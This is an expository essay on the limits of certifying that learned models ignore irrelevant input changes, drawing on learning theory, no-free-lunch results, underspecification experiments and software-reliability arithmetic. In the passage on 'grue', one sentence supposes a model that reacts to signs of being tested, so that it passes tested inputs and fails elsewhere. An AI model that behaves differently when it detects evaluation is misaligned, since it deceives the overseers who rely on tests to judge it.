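# Limits on guaranteeing that a learned model ignores irrelevant changes to its input

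## Invariance, coverage and three kinds of guarantee

A model is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. Engineers want models to have many invariances. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small shift to the left, and a customer's question has the same answer with or without a "hello" in front of it. But a learned model gets its behaviour from a finite set of examples, and its developers check it on another finite set. There are usually far too many irrelevant changes to try them all. Whether a finite record of good behaviour can guarantee an invariance depends on what "guarantee" means and what the record contains.

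### Invariance

Write f for the learned function. It takes an input x (an image, a sentence, a prompt) and returns an output f(x). Write T for a collection of irrelevant changes, which are changes to an input that leave the correct output as it was. Each t in T turns x into another input, t(x). The function f is invariant under T if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every t in T.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, state this condition for changes that form a group. Roughly, a collection of changes is a group if making any two in succession amounts to another change in the collection, and every change can be undone by a change in the collection. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Crops do not, because no crop restores the pixels that another removes. The variant set of x contains the inputs that can be reached from x by changes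 in T, and mathematicians call it an orbit when the changes form a group. Orbits divide the possible inputs into sets that do not overlap, and an invariant function is constant on each orbit. The definition of invariance does not require a group, so it also applies to edits to text, which seldom form one.

An invariant model can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every input is invariant. But if f is correct on a whole variant set, it is also invariant there, because every variant has the same correct answer. So if f gives different answers to x and t(x), at least one is wrong, and a tester can detect the error without knowing the correct answer.

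*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) lists looser uses of the term, such as "local invariance" and "approximate invariance", but here "invariance" means the strict condition above. For a language model, "the same output" has to mean the same answer, since the wording can vary harmlessly. People can also disagree about what belongs in T. For example, rotating a photograph of a cell by 180 degrees is harmless, but rotating a 6 that way turns it into a 9.

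### Training data and what lies outside it

Learning theory usually assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution, the training distribution. Its support is the region of inputs with positive probability. A test set is another sample, usually from the same distribution, that the developer keeps out of training and uses to estimate how often the model errs. A test set from the same distribution also lacks the inputs that the distribution leaves out. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on testing language software, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that held-out test sets often contain the same biases as the training data.

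*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives an example of how a learned function can fail outside the support of the training distribution. There are four possible inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. Flipping the sign is an irrelevant change, and the correct answer is always 0. The training distribution produces only 1 and 2. A function that answers 0 for positive numbers and 1 for negative ones has zero error under that distribution but violates the invariance at every input. More data from the same distribution would never reveal the violation. The paper also gives a version with images, in which a classifier is right about every upright or slightly tilted car and wrong about cars that are upside down.

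The constant function 0 fits the same training data equally well. Which of the two functions a learning method returns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some functions that fit the training data over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so they prefer functions that treat a shifted object like an unshifted one.

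Engineers can also teach an invariance through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of training examples with their labels kept. In the four-number example, adding −1 and −2 with the label 0 rules out the bad function. Bouyahia and colleagues describe augmentation as widening the support, and they note that many collections of changes are too large to apply in full. Ten items in a list already have 3,628,800 orderings, and an image can be rotated by infinitely many angles. Engineers therefore usually apply a finite random sample of the changes and leave the rest untried.

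An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the model errs, though the correct answer has not changed. A deliberate search can find failures that random trials would almost never hit. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues ran black-box tests of invariance on commercial software that classifies the sentiment of a text. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not change the sentiment, but Google's model failed in 20.8% of cases. It failed in 15.1% when they swapped people's names. Those figures describe the product as it was in late 2019, but the method needs only access to the model, so it suits any system whose owner keeps the internals private.

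### Two kinds of coverage

Coverage can mean the part of the possible inputs, or the part of the possible kinds of change, that the training or test cases contain. Confusing these two meanings is a common error.

Suppose a developer has tested a model on questions with typing mistakes and on questions with greetings. If a user sends a new question with a typing mistake, the developer has tested that kind of change but not that question, so the issue is coverage of inputs. If another user pastes a tested question into the middle of a long email, and the tests included nothing of that sort, the issue is coverage of kinds of change. Ten times as many test questions with typing mistakes and greetings would improve the coverage of inputs, but they still would not cover questions placed inside longer text.

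In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained image-recognition networks from scratch on distorted photographs from 16 categories, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. A network consistently beat human observers on the exact distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance level on uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network had seen no uniform noise in training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) warns more generally that improvement on any fixed, finite set of benchmark corruptions may carry over poorly to corruptions unlike them.

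A network can also fail to ignore a familiar kind of change when it has seen too few examples of the class being changed. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested networks on datasets where a few classes have many examples and most have few. The networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even when the training procedure compensated for the imbalance. Changes of lighting and background affect pictures of every class in much the same way, yet the networks did not reliably apply what they had learned from the large classes to the small ones.

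These experiments used fairly small networks. At least part of the apparent progress in larger models comes from training data that covers more kinds of images. CLIP, an image model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, does well on drawings and other renditions that earlier networks handled poorly. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes training CLIP models on web data filtered so that its style differed strictly from that of the test images, and reports that a significant portion of CLIP's performance depended on training examples from the test domain.

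For language models, the list of kinds of change is longer and less settled. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts prompt changes into seven families, six of which preserve the meaning. The families include rewording, reformatting and padding with material the question does not need. A model's stability under one kind of change is weak evidence of its stability under another. In one set of experiments in *Brittlebench* (2026), word-level changes lowered the scores of all three models tested, while padding especially harmed the Mistral and Gemma models. Prompt augmentation, another group of changes in the benchmark, moderately lowered Mistral's scores, barely affected Phi-4-mini's and slightly raised Gemma's. All three models are small, so these effects may differ in size for the largest current systems.

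The border between the two kinds of coverage depends partly on how changes are classified. If developers tested a model on English typing mistakes, a French typing mistake could count as a new kind of change or as a familiar kind on a new input. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either classification, so anyone who makes a claim about coverage has to list the kinds of change they have in mind.

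### Three kinds of guarantee

A universal guarantee is a claim that the equation defining the invariance holds for every input x and every t in T, so a single counterexample refutes it. Such a guarantee is also difficult to give for ordinary language because nobody has a complete list of the changes that preserve meaning.

A statistical guarantee is a claim, at a stated confidence, that violations are rarer than a stated rate under a stated distribution. In symbols, the claim is that

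Pr[ f(t(x)) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε, at confidence 1 − δ,

where a stated random process picks x and t. Failures may exist, as long as that process seldom produces them. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives a typical specification of this form: the probability of a safe response to prompts from a given distribution is at least 0.99. The certifier draws independent prompts, counts the good responses and computes an interval for the true probability. The distribution is the hard part to justify. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, observe that developers rarely know which distribution of disturbances a model will meet in practice, and that the bell-shaped or uniform noise common in research is only illustrative.

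A worst-case guarantee is a claim that no member of an explicitly named set of inputs or changes, however rare, causes a violation. The set might be all images within a certain distance of a given photograph, or all prompts on a list. The claim does not cover anything outside the set.

Wang and colleagues compare the worst-case and statistical notions precisely by giving a model two scores at each input, for a given set of permitted disturbances. The worst-case score is 1 if the model answers correctly under every permitted disturbance and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic score is the chance that the model answers correctly under a random permitted disturbance. An input with a worst-case score of 1 also has a probabilistic score of 1, but an input with a worst-case score of 0 may have a probabilistic score of 0.999999. The average worst-case score over inputs therefore can't exceed the average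 probabilistic score, and it can be far lower. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a case from 2021 in which adding random disturbances during training raised probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

Some guarantees fall between statistical and worst-case ones. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) sets a tolerance ρ and requires that, at each input, the answer stay correct under all but a fraction ρ of the disturbances. Wang and colleagues take the lowest probabilistic score over a family of distributions. If that family includes every distribution, even those that put all their weight on a single disturbance, the result equals the worst-case score. A statistical guarantee that must hold for every distribution is therefore no easier to meet than a worst-case one.

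Worst-case claims also differ in when the adversary has to choose. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) studies an adversary who must commit to one change before seeing the input. Suppose there are 100 equally common requests and 100 rewordings, and each rewording causes an error on only one request, a different one for each rewording. The model's worst-case error rate is then 1% against an adversary who commits in advance and 100% against one who reads the request first.

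### One request with twenty surface features

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers, and one customer wants to know the deadline for returning a pair of shoes. The request can vary in 20 surface features, such as a greeting, capitals or a closing "thanks", each of which is either present or absent. The features can occur in any combination, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 variants of the request. None of the features affects the deadline, so every variant has the same correct answer. The developer has tested 10,000 variants and found no failures.

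The tested variants are just under 1% of the variant set, and 1,038,576 remain. The developer could test them all in this case, since the whole set would take about 17 minutes at a thousand queries a second. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a complete run without failures would prove the worst-case guarantee for these variants. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* takes its title from a maxim by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, but notes that testing does show the absence of bugs when the possible inputs are finite and somebody tests them all.

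Testing every variant quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 possible inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample of inputs, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. A request with 54 yes/no features instead of 20 would also have 2^54 variants, and testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take some 570,000 years.

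The 10,000 tests, all of which passed, might well include each of the 20 features both present and absent, and still omit 99% of the combinations. They also include no other request, such as a question about a late parcel, and no twenty-first feature, such as a translation into Portuguese. If the model failed on just one of the 1,048,576 variants, both the worst-case guarantee for this request and the universal guarantee would be false. But if every variant were equally likely, the failure rate would be less than one in a million, which would still satisfy most statistical guarantees.

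## The argument that finite cases leave other inputs undetermined

The developer in the shoe example has 10,000 clean tests and 1,038,576 untested variants. The argument that such a record cannot guarantee an invariance has four premises:

1. The cases are finite and do not exhaust the inputs.
2. The functions that the model might be include some that agree with an invariant function on every case and break the invariance elsewhere.
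3. The only evidence about the model is its behaviour on the cases.
4. A universal guarantee has to exclude every function that breaks the invariance.

If all four premises hold, there is no universal guarantee, because at least one function that breaks the invariance fits all the evidence. The same reasoning rules out a worst-case guarantee for a named set if the tests miss any member of the set. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few people would dispute that the cases are finite, and the last premise only spells out what "universal" means. The main disagreement is about which functions the model might be and whether the tester knows anything beyond the test results.

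### A proof for the twenty features

Let h be the function that gives the right deadline for all 1,048,576 variants of the request, and let g agree with h everywhere except at one untested variant, where it gives a wrong deadline. Then g passes all 10,000 tests but breaks the invariance. There is one such function for each untested variant, so 1,038,576 functions with a single failure pass the tests. If failures can occur in any combination, 2^1,038,576 patterns of right and wrong answers are consistent with the test results, and only one of them contains no failure.

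Exact certification requires testing every variant, even if the tester chooses each test after seeing all the earlier results. Suppose an imaginary opponent supplies the results, with no particular function in mind, and answers "no failure" every time. After 1,048,575 tests, one variant remains. The opponent can then say that the model fails on it or that it doesn't, and either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. A tester who certified the whole set before testing that variant could therefore be wrong.

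Choosing the tests at random does not solve this problem either. If the model fails on exactly one variant, 10,000 different tests chosen at random have a 0.95% chance of including it.

### Grue and no free lunch

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about science in general with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is observed before some future time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the examined emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims disagree about every emerald not examined by then. The counterpart for a model would be a function that answers correctly on the tested variants and wrongly on all the others. A model that reacted to signs of being tested would come close to this, even though such a function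 looks contrived.

We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. For somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" means grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read the riddle as a problem about describing induction. Even if we knew that past patterns continue, we would still have to choose which of the many past patterns to continue.

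The no-free-lunch theorems, which date from the 1990s, are about average performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's simplest version for classifiers starts with a finite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning method is given the correct labels of some, but not all, of the inputs and returns a function that labels every input. Its error outside the training set is the share of unseen inputs that this function labels wrongly. The average of this error over all possible labellings of the inputs, weighted equally, is exactly 1/2 for every learning method and every choice of training inputs.

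Their example is predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from three yes/no features (temperature, colour and smell), which allow eight possible bowls. If the training data cover six of them, the remaining two can have four combinations of labels. Whatever a method predicts for those two bowls, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two combinations and neither right in the last. Its error on those bowls, averaged over the four combinations, is therefore 1/2.

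Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies his original results to cross-validation, which trains each learning method on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and keeps the best one. Under the equal-weight average, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst one, does equally well on unseen inputs.

The argument depends heavily on the averaging assumption. If every pattern of right and wrong answers in the shoe example gets equal weight, each untested variant has an even chance of failing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer should then still expect 519,288 failures among the untested variants, which no developer would believe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because results on some inputs then carry no information about any others.

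Wolpert uses this distribution as a tool for comparing methods and does not claim that real problems follow it. He adds that anyone defending a particular method must argue that the real distribution is uneven in a way that favours that method, not just that it is uneven. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever assumes a distribution. They defend a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

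The argument against a universal guarantee requires only one function that passes the tests and fails elsewhere. It assigns no weights to functions, so the objections to equal weighting do not affect it.

### When a few tests are enough

The proof allowed the model to be any function of the 20 features. Suppose instead that the output is a number, such as the deadline in days, and that the tester knows it has the form

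f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Mathematicians call such a function affine. The tester first sends the plain request with no features, which reveals w₀. Then the tester sends 20 more requests with one feature each, which reveal w₀ + w₁, w₀ + w₂ and so on. If all 21 outputs are equal, every weight from w₁ to w₂₀ is zero, and the model gives the same answer to all 1,048,576 variants. So 21 tests prove the worst-case guarantee for the whole variant set.

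The tests have to be well chosen. Suppose each of 10,000 tests contains both the greeting and the closing "thanks", or neither. If the greeting adds five days to the stated deadline and the "thanks" subtracts five, the two effects cancel in every test. A request with a greeting and no "thanks" would get a deadline five days too late.

Many functions fall between affine and arbitrary. Features may interact; for example, capitals may change the answer only when there is also a greeting. If the tester knows that at most k features interact at once, testing every variant with k or fewer features present is enough to determine the function. No smaller set of tests is enough, because the function has one unknown weight for each of these variants.

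| Most features that interact at once | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 4 | 6,196 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 20 (any function) | 1,048,576 |

The developer's 10,000 tests could therefore settle the matter if at most four features interact and the tests include the right 6,196 variants. If five features interact, 10,000 tests are too few, whichever variants they include.

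The number of tests needed also depends on how much each test reveals. Suppose the model computes an affine score but the tester sees only whether the score is positive, which decides between "yes" and "no". For any variant v, let the score be the number of features in which a request differs from v, minus one half. This score is affine, negative at v and positive at every other variant, so the model outputs "no" only for v. Since such a function exists for each variant, the opponent's strategy works again, and the tester needs all 1,048,576 tests, compared with 21 if the tester sees the score itself.

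So the number of tests needed depends on how rich the class of candidate functions is, and the tests alone cannot establish that class. As long as some variant is untested, any finite list of outputs that fits an affine function also fits functions that are not affine. Knowledge of the class has to come from the model's design or from inspecting its internals, so a tester who uses it is no longer relying on behaviour alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a related point about learning methods. Many standard methods take data and a chosen set of candidate functions, and learning theory justifies those methods relative to that choice. For an ordinary neural network, the choice rules out very little, because a large enough network can represent any function of 20 yes/no features.

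### The preference for simple functions

A network that can represent a function may still be very unlikely to learn it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data and neural networks are both strongly biased towards simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given output. Almost all random strings have close to the maximum complexity. For example, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to far below the size that random labels would need.

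They also tested the networks' own biases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained language models with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance. When the researchers arranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, as images, small convolutional networks still learned to predict the labels, even though neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated.

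This is a good reply to the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems make learning hopeless. It also gives the shoe developer a reason to expect that untested variants mostly behave like the tested ones. But it does not rule out an exception, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each extra bit in a function's shortest description halves its probability. A function that fails on one variant can be described by the invariant function's description plus "except at" and the 20 yes/no values that identify the variant. This adds 20 bits plus some overhead, say ten bits, so each such function is about a billion times less probable than the invariant one. But 1,038,576 of them are consistent with the tests, and together they have about a thousandth of the invariant function's probability. The 10,000 tests have lowered that total by only 1%.

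The overhead of ten bits is a guess, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "except at" takes almost no bits, much as a speaker of "grue" and "bleen" finds those words basic. This worry is more philosophical than practical, because the networks people train seem to favour functions that people also find simple. Exceptions with short descriptions, such as "unless the whole request is in capitals", are a more practical concern, because a preference for simplicity does little to exclude them.

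The mathematical guarantee that comes out of this approach is a statistical one. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound in which, at confidence 1 − δ, the error rate of a function h on new inputs from the training distribution exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ],

where K is the complexity of h in bits. If h takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes no errors on 10,000 examples, its true error rate is below about 19% at 99% confidence. More examples or a simpler function would lower that figure, but no finite number of examples brings it to zero. Nor does it apply to inputs from another distribution. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems that a learner cannot solve from the unusual or adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails.

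A simple function can also be the wrong one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A classifier could label most of these correctly from the background, but it would then mislabel a bird in a street. A rule based on shape need not be simpler than one based on background. Which features the classifier should use also depends on the task, since colour and texture can be better guides than shape for traffic signs or medical images.

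### Networks with equal scores and different behaviour

The functions described so far, which pass the tests and fail elsewhere, were constructed on paper. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied whether ordinary training produces such functions. They trained the same model many times, keeping the architecture and data fixed and varying a choice that should not matter, such as the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They checked that the resulting models did about equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance.

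For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from the same pre-trained starting point. The stress tests included ImageNet test images corrupted at the highest of five levels, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

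| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrupted | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and the BiT copies varied by a similar factor on images with changed contrast. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. This is less surprising given that the copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary images, which left little variation to correlate with anything. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on ordinary images is a better guide to robustness among models that differ greatly in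 size and training data.

The premise requires functions that agree on every case, but the networks in this experiment only had equal scores. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test images, and two copies of BiT on about 6%, so a tester who compared individual answers could have told them apart without any stress test. On ObjectNet the disagreement rose to 51% and 25%, though some of that increase is expected because networks make more errors on harder images and so have more chances to disagree. The experiment does show that networks with the same good held-out score can still answer differently, and that something as arbitrary as a random seed can determine those differences.

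The language experiments in the same paper come closer to testing invariance. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had the models score "a doctor is walking" against "a man is walking" and against "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. Swapping the man for the woman should leave the score unchanged, but the score often shifted, and it tended to shift towards the woman in professions that employ more women. The correlation between this shift and the share of women in the profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models. So models that performed almost equally well on the task differed a great deal in how far they ignored gender.

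Medical images gave a similar result. Ten models that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 images from that camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain all of it (p = 0.007).

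The paper's clearest example of exact agreement on the observed cases is a simulated epidemic. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 5% with the second. The pair that a fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point. More early data would not help much, but separately measuring how long patients stay infectious would resolve the ambiguity.

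Teney and colleagues deliberately searched for such functions. They trained several networks at once on the same data and penalized any two that were sensitive to the same changes in an input. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural images, because networks that differed only in their response to meaningless pixel noise would be of little interest. On a task of answering questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. Identical answers come closer to the premise than equal scores do. But because the penalties pushed the models to differ, the result shows that the architecture can represent such functions but doesn't show how often ordinary training would find them.

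Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the training distribution cannot identify the model that will do best on other distributions without added assumptions. They also propose measuring underspecification as the size of the largest set of functions that fit the data but disagree with one another on almost every input from a new distribution, as a share of all candidate functions. This definition is too strict to apply literally to yes/no outputs. At least two of any three functions must agree on each input, so the set can never have more than two members. Counting the different ways to fit the data still makes sense, but the formula needs a weaker condition on disagreement.

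The networks in these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and are small by current standards, so the figures are not estimates for today's models. The ambiguity has less to do with size. It arises because equal scores on everything the developer measures give no reason to choose one function over another.

### When a learner cannot tell two inputs apart

In some cases, one can also prove that a particular learning method will fail to pick out the right function. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, begin with a puzzle. Suppose the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good, and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Are YY and YZ good or bad? Most people immediately answer that YY is good and YZ is bad, because the good words repeat a letter. They ask whether a neural network can learn this from examples that contain neither Y nor Z.

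Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learning method gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a map that turns each word into a word, and let τ(D) be the training data after τ has changed every word in it and left the ratings alone. The theorem has two conditions:

- The map leaves the training data as they were: τ(D) = D.
- The method is indifferent to the map, so that changing the training words and the new word together leaves the rating as it was: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

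Then L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w), so the method gives w and τ(w) the same rating. The equality holds because L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) by the first condition, and L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w) by the second.

In the puzzle, let τ swap Y and Z in the second position of a word and change nothing else. No training word contains Y or Z, so τ does not change the training data. It turns YY into YZ. If the learning method is invariant under τ, it must give YY and YZ the same rating, so at least one rating is wrong.

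The result also means the method breaks an invariance. Replacing letters consistently, so that AA becomes YY and AG becomes YZ, never changes whether a word repeats its letter. A network that has learned its training data rates AA as good and AG as bad. Since it gives YY and YZ the same rating, its rating must change for at least one of the two replacements.

Whether a network meets the second condition depends on how the letters are encoded. In one-hot encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's position and 0 everywhere else, and a word is two such lists joined together. The map τ swaps the last two of the 52 numbers. Both are 0 in every training example, so the examples never affect the weights attached to those numbers. The two sets of weights start from the same random distribution, and training treats both sets the same way. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove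 that, with this encoding and under fairly mild conditions on the network, the second condition holds for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps on random batches of data.

Because the starting weights are random, the proof is about probabilities. A single trained network may happen to rate YY above YZ, but over many training runs the ratings of the two words have the same distribution, so the method has no tendency to rate them correctly.

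The experiments agree with the theory even where its assumptions don't quite hold. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks on the 24 doubled words from AA to XX and on 48 words with two different letters, and repeated this 40 times. With one-hot encoding, the networks nearly always learned the training words, but their ratings of YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY showed no sign of the rule. The same happened with an encoding that gave each letter a random vector orthogonal to all the others.

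A third encoding marked each letter with three 1s among 26 positions, so different letters could share 1s. Training on other letters could therefore affect the weights the network used for Y and Z. These networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, although they did not fully learn the rule. The effect was weaker in a network that read the two letters one after the other.

One could also add words with Y or Z to the training data. A single example, such as YY rated "good", breaks the first condition because τ would turn it into YZ rated "good". The proof of failure then no longer applies, but the network may still fail to learn the rule.

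## What a clean test record shows

The 10,000 clean tests in the shoe example cannot prove that every variant works, but they can support a statistical guarantee if the developer chose them at random. Suppose each test was an independent draw in which all 1,048,576 variants were equally likely. If the model fails on a share p of the variants, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Its probability falls to 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

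p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 tests, p is about 0.03%, so at 95% confidence the model fails on at most about 314 variants. At 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, or about 483 variants. One failure in 10,000 tests would raise the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, or 497 variants.

The 95% means that if more than 314 variants failed, fewer than 5% of such random samples would contain no failures. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model has at most 314 failing variants, which also depends on how plausible failures were before the tests.

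### Hand-picked tests and different users

The calculation holds only if the variants are drawn at random. Suppose the developer instead wrote the 10,000 variants by hand and never put more than five surface features into one request, because longer combinations look odd. Only 21,700 variants have five features or fewer. The other 1,026,876, or 98%, could all fail and the test record would still be clean. No formula turns the number of hand-picked tests passed into a failure rate. Such tests may well be better than random ones at finding failures, though, since an experienced tester knows where to look.

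Random tests can also mislead if customers phrase their requests differently from the testers. Suppose each customer has a 10% chance of including each of the 20 features, independently of the others. Then 12% of customers send the plain request, which has none of the features. The developer's random draw was no more likely to pick the plain request than any other variant. A model that failed only on the plain request would therefore almost certainly pass, and 12% of customers would get the wrong deadline.

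If no variant is more than c times as common among customers as in the testers' distribution, the customers' failure rate is at most c times the rate in that distribution. Here c is about 127,000, so a limit of 0.03% for the testers' distribution becomes a useless limit of far more than 100% for customers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same difficulty with ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Operating systems, for example, are much more reliable at some sites than at others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

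### Property testing

In property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, researchers study how few queries it takes to distinguish functions that have a property from functions that are far from having it. A function is ε-far from invariant if making it invariant would require changing its output on at least a fraction ε of inputs. To check for this, a tester picks a random input and a random member of that input's variant set, then compares the function's outputs on the two.

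An invariant function passes every check, while a function that is ε-far from invariant fails each check with probability at least ε. Let s be the share of a variant set's members that have the most common output. Making the function constant on that set requires changing a share 1 − s of the outputs. For any first input, a random second member has the same output with probability at most s, so the check fails with probability at least 1 − s. Averaged over the variant sets, this failure probability is at least ε.

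The probability that such a function passes n checks is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that means about 300 checks. This number doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible, so 300 checks are enough even for a request with 54 features, where testing every variant would take about 570,000 years.

A function with fewer violations may still pass. Under the formula, detecting a single failing variant among 1,048,576 with 95% probability requires 3.1 million random checks, three times as many as checking every variant once. Ruling out that failure with certainty requires checking them all, as the opponent's strategy showed.

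### Very low failure rates in safety-critical software

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years. Demonstrating that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

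Repairing faults found during testing does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it did not.

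Engineers have also tried to avoid long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and failed independently, some two of them would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system over 300 times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

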